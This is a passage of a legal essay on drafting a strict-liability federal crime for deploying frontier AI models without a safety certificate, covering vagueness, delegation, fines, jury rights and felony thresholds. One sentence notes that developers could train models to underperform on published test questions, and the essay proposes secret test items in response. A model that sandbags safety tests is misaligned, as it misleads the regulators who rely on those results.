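
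Prosecutors could reasonably reply that the Court in *Johnson* objected to judging an imaginary typical crime, and said it did not doubt laws that ask juries to apply words such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A jury would be doing the latter if it judged the release of a particular model. Juries also decide whether drivers took unreasonable risks, and in 1913 the Court upheld criminal charges under an antitrust law that turned on whether a restraint of trade was "undue". Under these precedents, courts would probably uphold the phrase in an offence of negligence or recklessness, where the jury asks what the developer should have known or did know. A strict-liability version is much more likely to fail, because developers could be convicted for honest errors in an uncertain scientific judgement.

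Under food and drug law, a company can commit a strict-liability misdemeanour by departing from "current good manufacturing practice". A federal court in New York rejected a vagueness challenge to that phrase in 1968. By then, drug makers had an established body of practice, and the FDA had published regulations describing it. But frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks that differ from one another, and their practice changes with each generation of models. If an AI statute referred to "current good safety practice", juries would have to identify a custom that hardly exists.

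### How much can an agency decide?

An agency can replace vague words with detailed rules, which raises the separate question of delegation. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and Congress can't give it away. But Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down a statute for breaking this rule, both times in 1935.

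Criminal cases have usually followed the same approach. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the defendants had grazed sheep in a forest reserve without the permit that a Department of Agriculture regulation required. Congress had told the Secretary of Agriculture to regulate the use of the reserves and preserve the forests, and had itself made it a crime to break his rules. The Court upheld the charges because Congress had set the punishment and limited the purposes for which the Secretary could make rules.

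*Touby v. United States* (1991) upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of controlled substances through a faster procedure. Congress passed it because making a new designer drug wasn't a crime until the drug was listed, which took months. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made a stimulant known as "Euphoria" while a temporary listing was in force. They argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when an agency's decision can send people to prison. The Court said this was unclear but didn't need to decide it, because the statute would pass a stricter test anyway. The Attorney General had to find an imminent hazard to public safety, consider the drug's history of abuse and its risk to public health, and give 30 days' notice. The listing lapsed after a year, though he could extend it by up to six months.

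The Court has still not answered the question that *Touby* left open, but in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it rejected a similar argument about money. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that a law raising revenue needs a numerical cap, which Congress had not set. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, declined to create a special rule. She found enough guidance in the statute, which required contributions to be "sufficient" for the programme and described whom it should serve and with what. The challengers also objected that Congress had called universal service an "evolving level" of service for the agency to update. The Court held that an agency may update a programme as technology changes, as long as the statutory criteria still bind it.

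A safety agency could make the same argument if Congress told it to revise AI tests as models improve. But *Consumers' Research* was not a criminal case, and a defendant facing jail has a stronger claim to a special rule than a telephone company required to pay money.

### The motorcyclist without a taillight

An important recent dispute over whether Congress can let officials define crimes began in May 2021 at Moon Rocks, an area of federal land near Reno, Nevada. Rangers accused Gregory Pheasant of riding a motorcycle at night without a taillight, refusing to stop and spraying them with dirt and rocks. A 1976 statute lets the Secretary of the Interior make rules for the "management, use, and protection" of such land, and anyone who "knowingly and willfully" breaks them faces up to 12 months in prison. A district judge dismissed the taillight charge, which rested on one of the Secretary's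 rules, holding that Congress had given the Secretary unlimited power to invent crimes.

The federal appeals court for the western states reversed that ruling in *United States v. Pheasant* (2025). Judge Eric Miller wrote that Congress had created the crime by making it an offence to break the rules, and that backing the rules with criminal penalties didn't make the power to write them more legislative. The court held that the statute supplied an intelligible principle because it required the Secretary to balance uses such as recreation, timber and wildlife and to avoid permanently damaging the land.

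In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, over two dissents. Judge Patrick Bumatay argued that Congress must itself define the criminal act and the penalty, even if it leaves some details to officials. Judge Lawrence VanDyke wanted a stricter test, "meaningful constraint", for any delegation that carries criminal penalties. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because Pheasant had not yet stood trial. It compared the taillight rule to officials' decisions about which drugs to control and where people may lawfully cross the border.

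On 7 December 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Only Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, according to Raw Story's *Rogue Trump justice turns on colleagues over president's power to make crimes* (2026). He complained that the government could not point to an act of Congress that made riding without a taillight a crime, and asked who could say whether a taillight rule fell within such an unbounded mandate. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports that the Court had also turned down a nondelegation challenge to a law on refrigerants in June. Refusing a case doesn't settle the law, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, and the Court doesn't seem eager to change the test.

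An AI offence would be more open to legal challenge than the taillight rule, for two reasons. Prosecutors in Pheasant had to prove a knowing and wilful violation, which a strict-liability offence would not require. The Ninth Circuit also relied partly on Congress's very broad power over federal land, which wouldn't support a law about private companies' software.

A careful drafter can make up for both by having Congress define the criminal act. Bumatay accepts a 1793 law that banned trading with Native American tribes without a licence and let officials decide who got one, because Congress had set the general prohibition and left officials to make exceptions. He also accepts early laws against forging official stamps, even though the Treasury chose the designs. A statute that banned deploying a covered model without a certificate, but let an agency choose the tests, would resemble these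 laws, so it should survive even if the Court adopts Bumatay's view. A statute that made it a crime to break "any safety rule" issued by the agency might not survive.

### Standards written outside the government

Private bodies write many technical standards, and an AI agency would be tempted to borrow them. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* describes the "private nondelegation doctrine", which restricts private actors' ability to exercise congressional power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry, because they were regulating their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a law that let private boards propose prices, which a government agency could approve, change or reject.

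The Court upheld the telephone fund under this test too. A private company prepares the quarterly estimates that determine how much carriers pay, and the agency can revise them. If the agency does nothing for 14 days, the figure takes effect. The Court considered this acceptable because the agency appoints the company's board, approves its budget and has the last word. An AI statute should give the government the same control over any private body whose standards can lead to a conviction, especially if frontier developers sit on that body, because the largest companies might otherwise write tests that they pass and their smaller rivals fail.

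It is less clear whether a crime can automatically adopt whatever a private body writes next year. The best precedent for this comes from drug law. The United States Pharmacopeia, a private non-profit organisation, publishes a book of standards for medicines. Under section 351 of title 21, a drug sold under a name listed in that book is adulterated if it falls short of the book's standard for strength, quality or purity, unless the label plainly states the difference. The definition includes supplements to the book, so a new supplement can change what is criminal. Congress has also adopted future state law. Under the Assimilative Crimes Act, someone on a military base can commit a federal crime by breaking the surrounding state's criminal law then in force, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958).

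Neither precedent matches perfectly. State legislatures, like Congress, answer to voters. The Pharmacopeia was already 28 years old, and pharmacists were using it for their own purposes, when Congress first relied on it in an 1848 law on imported drugs. A new committee writing AI tests, knowing that each test will become criminal law, would look more like a private legislature.

The usual solution is to name one edition of the standard. When a federal agency incorporates an outside document into a regulation by reference, the rules of the Office of the Federal Register limit the incorporation to the approved edition and exclude later revisions. A company can then find the exact text that binds it, and a public official has to adopt any change.

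The disadvantage of dated standards is that they become obsolete. The federal workplace rule on flammable liquids still rests largely on the 1969 edition of a private fire code. An old fire code is less of a problem than an old AI test, because the properties of petrol don't change. A hacking task that challenged the best models in 2027 might be so easy by 2029 that every model could complete it, and even harmless models would then fail the safety test. Dangerous models could also pass if a new kind of attack appears that the test doesn't cover. The agency should therefore have to review each test at least once a year, and any test it doesn't renew should expire.

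A developer that writes its own safety framework binds only itself, so the objection in *Carter Coal*, that companies were regulating their competitors, does not apply. But if Congress made it a crime to break whatever the framework contained, the developer would be defining the crime and could redefine it at any time. Such a law would be hard to defend under Bumatay's approach. A phrase such as "appropriate mitigations" would also be unclear to a jury, even though the accused wrote it. If Congress wants to make it a crime to break these frameworks, an agency should first approve the specific commitments the crime would cover, much as regulators approve the terms of a pollution permit.

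### Executive Order 14294

An executive order that President Trump signed on 9 May 2025 describes strict-liability regulatory crimes as "disfavored". Under Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, any new one must go through the review that the White House applies to significant regulations. According to the White House, the order is meant to ensure that nobody becomes a criminal for violating a regulation they had no reason to know about. It asks prosecutors to concentrate on people who knowingly break regulations and cause significant harm. Agencies must list the regulatory crimes they can enforce, and a new rule with criminal consequences should specify the mental state required for each element of the offence.

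Agencies have responded mainly by publishing guidance, as the Labor Department and others did in the summer of 2025, on when their staff should refer a case to prosecutors. Following the order, the guidance lists the harm or risk of harm, the possible gain to the accused, any specialised knowledge or industry licence the accused had, and any evidence that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. Beveridge & Diamond's *What the New Executive Order on “Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations”*, a law firm's analysis of environmental cases, predicted fewer but more severe prosecutions, centred on intentional misconduct. Another firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), thought the practical impact might be limited.

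The effect on prosecutors is harder to observe, because a decision not to charge someone usually leaves no public record. The Pheasant case suggests that the order hasn't made them abandon regulatory crimes. The Justice Department was still defending the taillight charge in May 2026, a year after Trump signed the order. Riding without a taillight is a fairly good example of the kind of offence the order was supposed to discourage, though the charge fits the order's priorities in some respects, since it requires a knowing violation and the rangers alleged much worse conduct than riding in the dark.

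The order couldn't stop Congress from creating a strict-liability AI crime, but it could slow the agency that writes the tests, since a rule that exposed companies to conviction without fault would need White House review. Tests of whether a model helps with nuclear or biological weapons might be exempt because, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14294*, the order doesn't cover regulations related to national security. Congress could set a deadline for the first tests and state in the statute that the safety condition has no mental element, so that the agency wouldn't be the one choosing strict liability.

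Prosecutors who followed the referral factors would probably treat a frontier developer as one of the better candidates for a charge, because it has specialised knowledge, can gain a great deal by launching early, and could cause great harm. The policy may not last in any case. President Biden revoked a similar order from Trump's first term (Bragg, McQuaid and Reynolds, 2025, *Key Insights on President Trump's Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement*). A statute intended to last for decades should not depend on either president's view.

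### Rewriting one vague clause

Suppose a bill begins with this sentence: "No person shall deploy a frontier model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm." As a strict-liability crime it would probably be void for vagueness, for the reasons in *Johnson* and *Colautti*. A repaired version could read:

> (a) No person shall deploy a covered model, or cause its deployment, without a certificate that the model scored below the limit on every test in the Schedule. (b) The Schedule names each test by title, edition and date. The Secretary may add or replace a test only by rule, and only to measure a model's ability to help make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to attack computers without human direction. (c) A change to the Schedule applies after 90 days to new deployments and after 180 days to models already available. (d) The Secretary shall answer a written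 question about a planned deployment within 30 days. A favourable answer bars prosecution of the person who asked, if that person disclosed the relevant facts and acted as described.

Clause (a) contains the whole criminal act. Jurors would not have to decide how much risk is reasonable, because the Secretary would have decided that when setting the limit for each test. The Secretary would set these limits through a public process, where companies and critics could dispute them before anyone faces a charge.

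Clause (b) limits the power delegated to the Secretary, who could update the tests but couldn't use them to punish, for example, a chatbot's political opinions. A private body could draft a test, but a new edition would have no criminal effect until the Secretary adopted it. The superintelligence bill's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence has no comparable limit.

The tests would have to be public enough to give developers notice, but publishing any questions about weapons could help an attacker. Developers could also train models to do badly on the published questions. The Secretary should therefore publish the method, the number of questions, the scoring rules and the limit, and let licensed testers keep the questions secret. Developers would still have fair warning, because they could have their models tested before release, and failing that test would not be a crime.

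The test also needs enough questions to give stable results. If the limit is 20% and a model tends to answer 20% of such questions correctly, it could easily score 16% one day and 24% the next on a 100-question test. Assuming the questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100, or 4 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points. Because some variation remains even on a larger test, guilt should depend on whether the company held a certificate, not on whether an expert witness gets a different score two years later.

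The grace period in clause (c) gives companies time to run a new test. If the Secretary published one on 1 March 2028, it would apply to new releases after 30 May and, after 28 August, to models already on the market. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish a release that was lawful when it happened, but Congress can later require the company to stop offering the model. That duty should cover only copies that the developer controls.

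Ninety days could be too long if researchers discovered that current models had a new dangerous ability. Congress could add an emergency procedure like the one in *Touby*, allowing the Secretary to introduce a test on 30 days' notice after finding an imminent hazard. The test would lapse after a year unless she adopted it in the ordinary way. Companies would have less warning, but the Court has accepted a similar arrangement for drugs, where the penalties are much heavier.

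Clause (d) builds on Marshall's remark that a business can ask a regulator what a rule means. American law offers two models. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials, a company can ask the Justice Department about a planned transaction. A favourable opinion creates a presumption that the transaction is lawful, which prosecutors can rebut. Under the law against kickbacks in federal health programmes, an advisory opinion binds both the government and the company that requested it. The health model is better for a strict-liability crime, because an honest company that asked first and received a wrong answer should not have to persuade a jury that it deserved to rely on that answer.

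The procedure would be most useful for questions such as whether a fine-tuned model needs a new certificate. If the Secretary missed the 30-day deadline, the company should be able to ask a court to order an answer, as with a late decision on a licence. There are so few frontier developers that the number of requests should be manageable. The Secretary should publish each answer with trade secrets removed. Only the company that asked could rely on the answer as a complete defence, but other companies would learn how the government reads the law before deciding what to do.

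## How large can the penalties be without proof of fault?

Without proof of fault, Congress can probably authorise up to one year in jail for an individual, and it can authorise fines for a company far larger than people usually expect for a misdemeanour. Judges treat a heavy penalty as evidence that Congress wanted prosecutors to prove a guilty mind, and heavier penalties give the accused more procedural rights. The ordinary federal cap on a company's fine, $200,000, is trivial for a frontier developer. A larger fine usually depends on how much the company earned from the offence or how long the offence lasted, and prosecutors have to prove those facts to a jury.

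### Why strict liability and small penalties go together

In December 1948 Joseph Morissette took three tons of spent practice-bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He told investigators he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge ruled that this was no defence and sentenced him to two months in prison or a $200 fine. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because theft is an ancient crime that has always required intent. Justice Robert Jackson contrasted it with public welfare offences, for which "penalties commonly are relatively small".

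Jackson relied partly on Benjamin Cardozo, who as a New York judge in 1918 upheld fines on employers who had broken a labour law without meaning to. Cardozo pointed out that the fines were moderate, and he expressly left open whether the state could imprison such employers.

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the case of the rifle that could fire automatically, Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, noted that the early public welfare cases nearly all involved fines or short jail terms, such as the $200 or six months that one Massachusetts law allowed in 1867. He wrote that those cases might suggest that felony punishment is "simply incompatible" with this kind of offence, but he declined to make that a rule. The Court held only that a severe penalty is a further sign that Congress wanted a mental-state requirement, and said Congress could remove that requirement from the gun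 law by saying so.

If an AI statute does say so, only the Constitution can limit the penalty, and constitutional law is less settled on this point. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company linked to a salmonella outbreak. The lead opinion treated the penalty as relatively small, but both judges in the majority also relied on evidence that the men had been negligent, and a third judge dissented. Even a short jail term for an executive who did nothing careless would therefore face a serious challenge.

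### The federal caps on fines

The general federal fines statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3571, sets maximum fines for nearly all federal crimes. It divides misdemeanours by their maximum jail term. Class A covers terms of more than six months and up to a year, and Classes B and C cover shorter terms.

| Type of offence | Individual | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Class B or C misdemeanour, no death | $5,000 | $10,000 |
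| Class A misdemeanour, no death | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Any misdemeanour resulting in death | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Felony | $250,000 | $500,000 |

A court can go above these amounts if the law creating the offence specifies a larger fine, or if the gain or loss from the offence justifies one. If that law sets a smaller maximum, these amounts apply instead, unless Congress has specifically exempted the offence. The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2024) gives the example of section 7203 of the tax code, which sets a maximum fine of $25,000 for an individual who fails to file a return. Section 3571 raises that maximum to $100,000. Similarly, food and drug law still sets a $1,000 fine for a first misdemeanour, but an executive can be fined up to $100,000.

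These amounts are small for a large AI company. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about $2,140 a second, so the company would take in the $200,000 maximum in a little over 90 seconds. If an unlawful deployment killed people, the cap would be $500,000, or less than four minutes of revenue, however many people died.

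### Twice the gain or loss

Under section 3571(d), if anyone makes money from the offence, or if it causes a financial loss to someone other than the defendant, the court can instead impose a fine of up to twice the gross gain or gross loss, whichever is greater. The rule applies to misdemeanours as well as felonies and doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind.

The opioid maker Endo Health Solutions shows how much difference this can make. In April 2024 it pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour count of shipping misbranded drugs, after its sales staff had promoted a painkiller as hard to crush or abuse without clinical data to support the claim. The court fined the company $1.086 billion, more than 5,400 times the ordinary cap, according to the Justice Department's *Opioid Manufacturer Endo Health Solutions Inc. Ordered to Pay $1.536B*. But Endo was bankrupt, and the government settled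 all its monetary claims for up to $464.9 million over ten years, according to the Justice Department's *Opioid Manufacturer Endo Health Solutions Inc. Agrees to Global Resolution*.

The Endo case leaves open whether courts would accept a billion-dollar fine on a company that had taken care. Endo agreed to the amount, so no jury examined how much it had gained. It also admitted that some of its sales managers knew about the claims, although prosecutors didn't have to prove that for the misdemeanour.

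### What the jury has to find

When a defendant contests the amount, prosecutors have to prove the gain or loss beyond a reasonable doubt. This follows from the Supreme Court's decision in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012). Southern Union had stored liquid mercury without a permit, an offence that carried a fine of up to $50,000 for each day. The indictment covered 762 days, so the trial judge calculated a maximum of $38.1 million, fined the company $6 million and ordered $12 million of community service. But the judge's instructions allowed jurors to convict if they found a violation on a single day, and the jurors were not asked how many days the violation lasted.

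The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that a jury must find any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises the maximum for a substantial criminal fine. When the case went back to the trial court, the judge decided that the right sentence was community service worth no more than $500,000, according to ELR's *United States v. Southern Union Co* (2013). That was about $17.5 million less than the original penalty, because one question was missing from the verdict form.

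The Justice Department now advises prosecutors who want a gain-based fine to allege the necessary facts in the indictment and ask for a special verdict, in which the jury answers specific questions. If they wait, they may lose the chance. ELR's *United States v. Citgo Petroleum Corp* describes a case in which the oil company had been convicted under the Clean Air Act and a law protecting migratory birds. Prosecutors proposed a fine of $2.09 million and $44 million in payments to local charities, but the judge refused the payments because they would have taken the total above the maximum fine. They then asked for a new jury to determine the company's gain. The judge refused that too, because section 3571(d) doesn't apply where it would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing. (An appeals court overturned the convictions in 2015 for unrelated reasons.)

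### A 30-day deployment

Suppose a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue sells access to a model for 30 days without the required certificate, and the model accounts for a fifth of its sales. The company takes in about $185 million a day, $37 million of it from the model. Over 30 days the model brings in $1.11 billion, and twice that is $2.2 billion.

Defence lawyers would dispute almost every step of this calculation. Many customers would have paid for the company's older, certified model if the new one had not been available. If that is true of three-quarters of sales, the offence brought in only $277 million. The company would also want to subtract its costs, and the result would depend on the accounting. Nolan reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the quarter but an operating loss of $567 million by the standard measure, which includes stock-based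 pay and $2 billion in charges for an employee donation programme.

| How the jury measures the gain | Gain over 30 days | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| All sales of the model | $1.11 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Only sales the older model would not have made | $277 million | $554 million |
| 15% margin on all sales of the model | $166 million | $333 million |
| 15% margin on the extra sales | $42 million | $83 million |
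| Company's standard operating result, a loss | None | $200,000 |

Section 3571 does not define "gross gain". Prosecutors would argue that "gross" means before costs are deducted. The defence could point to the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which take the term "pecuniary gain" from the same section and define it as the additional before-tax profit from the offence. That definition includes money the company saved, so prosecutors could count the cost of the tests it skipped. An overall loss would be a poor measure of the company's gain, since a company can lose money in a quarter and still profit from a particular product.

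Congress could settle the dispute by defining gain for this offence. Federal forfeiture law has a useful definition for lawful goods sold illegally. It deducts the direct cost of providing the goods from the money received, but does not deduct overheads. An AI company would deduct the cost of the computing power that answers customers' requests, but not the cost of its offices. If the direct costs came to 40% of sales, the gain in the example would be $665 million.

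Even a good definition of gain would not help much when a company uses an uncertified model only for its own research. The company would have no sales to count, and jurors would have to put a price on its head start over competitors. The other measure, twice the loss to others, works better after an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim can produce its repair bills. But the defence could argue that the hacking caused the loss, which would have happened even if the model had been certified.

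A fine for each day of deployment would avoid most of these arguments. Congress could, for example, set the maximum at 4% of the company's average daily revenue in the previous quarter, with a minimum of $1 million for laboratories with little revenue. For the company in the example, that is $7.4 million a day, or about $222 million over 30 days. A jury would still have to find the number of days and the revenue, because both raise the maximum. It could take the days from server logs and the revenue from audited accounts.

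### How counting offences multiplies the penalty

The maximum also depends on the unit of prosecution. Suppose the same company follows its uncertified release with four uncertified updates during the 30 days, and no gain-based fine applies. If each release or update is an offence, the company faces five counts and a maximum of $1 million. If each day is an offence, it faces 30 counts and a maximum of $6 million, which it would earn in about 47 minutes.

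Prosecutors have long used daily counts in environmental cases. The law firm Venable (1998) warned clients that each day of a continuing violation generally added $500,000 to a company's maximum fine. That is a large sum for many factories but would barely matter to the largest AI companies.

Extra counts matter much more to an executive. Thirty counts, each with a one-year maximum, add up to a 30-year maximum. A judge is very unlikely to impose that, since federal sentences imposed together run at the same time unless the judge or a statute provides otherwise. But the possibility of a 30-year sentence would help a defence lawyer argue that the penalty is no longer "relatively small" and that courts should not allow it without proof of fault. That is another reason to count each release only once when setting the maximum jail term, and to fine the company by the day.

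### Limits on very large fines

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government sought to keep the whole sum. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that this forfeiture would be grossly disproportionate to the offence, because the money was lawful and he could have taken it abroad if he had reported it.

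A developer that released a harmless model without a certificate could make a similar argument against a $2.2 billion fine. The argument would be weaker if the developer had skipped tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, because the rule exists to find out whether a model is harmless before anyone uses it. The Supreme Court has also not decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations. A daily amount that Congress wrote into the statute would be easier to defend than a multiple of disputed gains, since judges give weight to the legislature's view of how serious an offence is.

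The judge can impose less than the maximum penalty, and a careful company would get credit for its care at sentencing. The Justice Department's manual lists factors that judges must consider, including the defendant's resources, other people's losses and the need to take away illegal gains. Judges must also consider the circumstances of the offence. A company whose certificate lapsed for two days through a clerical error should expect a small fine, but one that released a model after its own staff objected should expect a larger one. Under strict liability, the argument about fault therefore comes after the verdict, when the rules of evidence are looser and the company can no longer win an acquittal.

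### Probation, forfeiture and restitution

A judge can put a company on probation as well as fine it. For a misdemeanour the term can be up to five years, and in *Frank v. United States* (1969) the Supreme Court accepted that Congress had made probation of that length available even for petty offences. The conditions can include a compliance programme and regular reports to the court. Companies often accept such duties in plea agreements. In February 2024 the discount chain Family Dollar pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour count over an Arkansas warehouse where fumigators killed 1,270 rodents, according to the Justice Department's *Family Dollar Stores LLC Pleads Guilty to Holding Consumer Products* (2024). The company and its parent accepted three years of compliance and reporting requirements and a fine and forfeiture totalling $41.675 million, whereas John Park was fined $50 a count for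 a similar offence.

For an AI developer, supervised compliance could be a heavier burden than the fine. A judge could require an independent examination of every new model for five years, during which the company might release dozens. If the company broke the conditions, the judge could sentence it again. For an individual, a judge can restrict work directly related to the offence, for example by barring an executive from approving releases. All conditions must relate to the offence or the purposes of sentencing. Because judges are poorly equipped to run an AI laboratory, the statute should let the court rely on the agency or a licensed verifier.

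Forfeiture takes property or money connected with the crime. Endo's sentence included $450 million in forfeiture, though the government agreed to credit payments that the reorganised company was making to public opioid funds. Courts can order forfeiture only where a statute authorises it, so Congress would have to include it in the AI law. Forfeiture has a large advantage for prosecutors because the Supreme Court held in 1995 that the right to a jury does not extend to it, so a judge can usually decide the amount on a lower standard of proof. Congress could therefore let courts take the proceeds of an unlawful release without the jury trial that a gain-based fine would need. Prosecutors and defendants would still argue about what counts as proceeds.

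The AI statute should also authorise restitution, which pays victims for their losses. The main federal restitution laws cover listed types of crime, mostly in title 18. For other crimes, such as food and drug offences, a judge can generally order restitution only as a condition of probation or of supervision after prison.

### When the accused gets a jury or a grand jury

The Constitution guarantees a jury for serious crimes but not for petty ones, and the Supreme Court presumes that a crime with a maximum sentence of six months or less is petty. In *District of Columbia v. Clawans* (1937), it considered dealing in second-hand property without a licence petty by nature and held that a possible 90 days in jail did not change that. Deploying a model without a certificate is also a failure to get permission, so if the maximum were six months, as it is for Congress's workplace-safety crime,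 a judge could probably try an executive without a jury.

Congress should not make each day of deployment a separate six-month offence. In *Lewis v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing several petty charges has no right to a jury even if the possible sentences add up to more than six months. An executive could therefore face a theoretical 15 years for a 30-day release without a jury trial. Avoiding a jury for executives would not save much time either, because a company facing a fine of millions of dollars would be entitled to one, and prosecutors would normally want to try the company and its executives together.

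The rules for bringing charges depend on a different threshold. The Fifth Amendment requires a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a charge, for any "infamous" crime. Under the federal rules, this means a crime with a possible sentence of more than one year. For a misdemeanour, prosecutors can file an "information", a written charge that needs only their signature, as they did with Endo and Family Dollar. A magistrate judge, who ranks below a district judge, can also handle the case if the accused agrees, as happened with Family Dollar.

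A maximum sentence of exactly one year therefore entitles an executive to a jury trial but lets prosecutors bring charges without a grand jury's approval. A maximum even one day longer would make the offence a felony, which requires that approval. Prosecutors investigating a frontier developer might still use a grand jury, because it can compel employees to testify and the company to hand over internal test results.

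## When should the offence become a felony?

The offence should become a felony if the accused knew that the model had no certificate, or lied to the regulator or a licensed verifier about the model's safety. Congress could probably also make a second violation a felony without requiring proof of knowledge, but it would gain little. Deaths alone should not turn the misdemeanour into a felony, because a careful company could then become a felon if somebody misused its model during a two-day lapse in its certificate.

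### How existing crimes become felonies

Section 333(a)(2) of title 21 of the U.S. Code turns a food and drug misdemeanour into a felony, raising the maximum prison sentence from one year to three, if the accused already has a final conviction under section 333 or acted "with the intent to defraud or mislead". Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that a repeat offender meant to deceive anyone. The maximum is 20 years for people who knowingly and intentionally adulterate a drug in a way that is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm.

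The Clean Water Act raises the penalty mainly according to what the polluter knew. Section 1319 of title 33 of the U.S. Code sets these maximum prison terms:

| Crime | What the accused knew | First conviction | Later conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent violation | Nothing, but failed to take proper care | 1 year | 2 years |
| Knowing violation | The facts that made up the violation | 3 years | 6 years |
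| Knowing endangerment | Also that it put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 15 years | 30 years |
| False statement or tampering with a monitor | That the statement was false, or that he was tampering | 2 years | 4 years |

Even the least serious of these crimes requires negligence, so the Act is a better model for the more serious offences above the misdemeanour than a precedent for a felony without fault. A polluter can be guilty of knowing endangerment even if nobody is hurt, but an individual is responsible only for what he himself was aware of or believed. Prosecutors can't attribute a subordinate's knowledge to him, but they can use evidence that he took steps to shield himself from the information. This would matter for an AI executive who told staff not to send him test results.

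Under federal drug law, a dealer in large quantities who would otherwise face at least 10 years in prison faces at least 20 if a user dies or suffers serious injury (U.S. Code, 2011). Prosecutors don't have to prove that the dealer expected the harm, but they must prove that he dealt in drugs knowingly or intentionally. They must also prove that the harm would not have happened without the drug. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction for causing a death because the customer had taken several drugs and the experts could not say that he would have lived without the dealer's heroin.

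Deceiving the regulator can be a separate crime, as it is under the Clean Water Act, or a reason to treat another violation as a felony. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that the felony provision in food and drug law covers intent to mislead government agencies as well as customers.

### The hawk-talon necklace

Federal courts have disagreed about whether Congress can create a felony that requires no guilty mind. The best-known dispute concerned the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, which protects wild birds. Violations were originally misdemeanours that required no guilty mind. In 1960 Congress made selling protected birds a felony, punishable by up to two years in prison, to punish commercial hunters more severely than recreational ones. It did not add a requirement of a guilty mind.

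Robert Wulff sold an undercover federal agent a necklace made of red-tailed hawk and great horned owl talons. His September 1983 indictment accused him of acting "knowingly". His lawyers asked the judge to strike that word because the statute didn't require it, and the prosecutors agreed. The defence then argued that a felony conviction without proof of knowledge would be unconstitutional. The judge dismissed the case, and the government appealed.

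In *United States v. Wulff* (1985), the Sixth Circuit sided with Wulff, holding that a crime can do without criminal intent only if the penalty is relatively small and a conviction does not gravely damage the offender's reputation. The court found that the bird felony met neither condition, because two years in prison was not a small penalty and a convicted felon in Michigan lost the right to own a gun or sit on a jury. The judges suspected that Congress had left out a mental-state requirement by oversight, but they thought they couldn't supply one because the crime did not come from the common law, the body of law that judges developed before modern statutes.

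The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Engler* (1986). A jury convicted Edward Engler, a Pennsylvania trapper, of selling protected bird parts to undercover agents, but the trial judge followed *Wulff* and threw out those convictions. On appeal, even the government conceded that the Constitution required some mental state, and it asked the court to read one into the statute. The majority rejected the concession. It noted that the Supreme Court had upheld a law on unregistered hand grenades with a ten-year maximum, and it thought the difference between a six-month misdemeanour and a two-year felony was too small to decide a constitutional question. It asked instead whether people would be surprised to learn that the conduct was not innocent, and decided that sellers of protected birds would not be.

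Judge Leon Higginbotham thought the statute required some culpability, and he agreed that Engler's convictions should stand only because the jury had found that Engler acted knowingly. An agent had told Engler that selling hawk claws was illegal, and Engler later telephoned to offer him some. Higginbotham warned that under the majority's approach, a tourist who picked up a dead bird by the roadside and sold it to a neighbour could become a felon without knowing that the species was protected. Since the jury had found knowledge, the majority didn't need to decide whether someone could be convicted of the felony without it, which makes *Engler* a weaker precedent than it first appears.

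On 10 November 1986 Congress added the words "shall knowingly" to the felony for bird sales, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. ELR's *United States v. Engler* dates the Third Circuit's decision to 26 November, so the court upheld wording that Congress had replaced 16 days earlier. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Migratory Bird Treaty Reform Act of 1998* (1998) explains that Congress was responding to *Wulff* and also reaffirmed strict liability for the misdemeanours. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that courts still generally treat hunting, killing or trapping protected birds without a permit as a strict-liability misdemeanour, though they disagree about accidental deaths at places such as wind farms.

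Until 1998, a hunter who shot migratory game birds over land baited with grain was guilty of a misdemeanour even if he had no idea the bait was there. Congress changed the law that year, and prosecutors must now prove that he knew or reasonably should have known. The Senate committee thought the old rule unfair because even a diligent hunter might be unable to find out whether a neighbouring field was baited. The same concern for fairness favours tying the AI misdemeanour to a certificate, which a developer can always check.

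### Repetition and harm without a guilty mind

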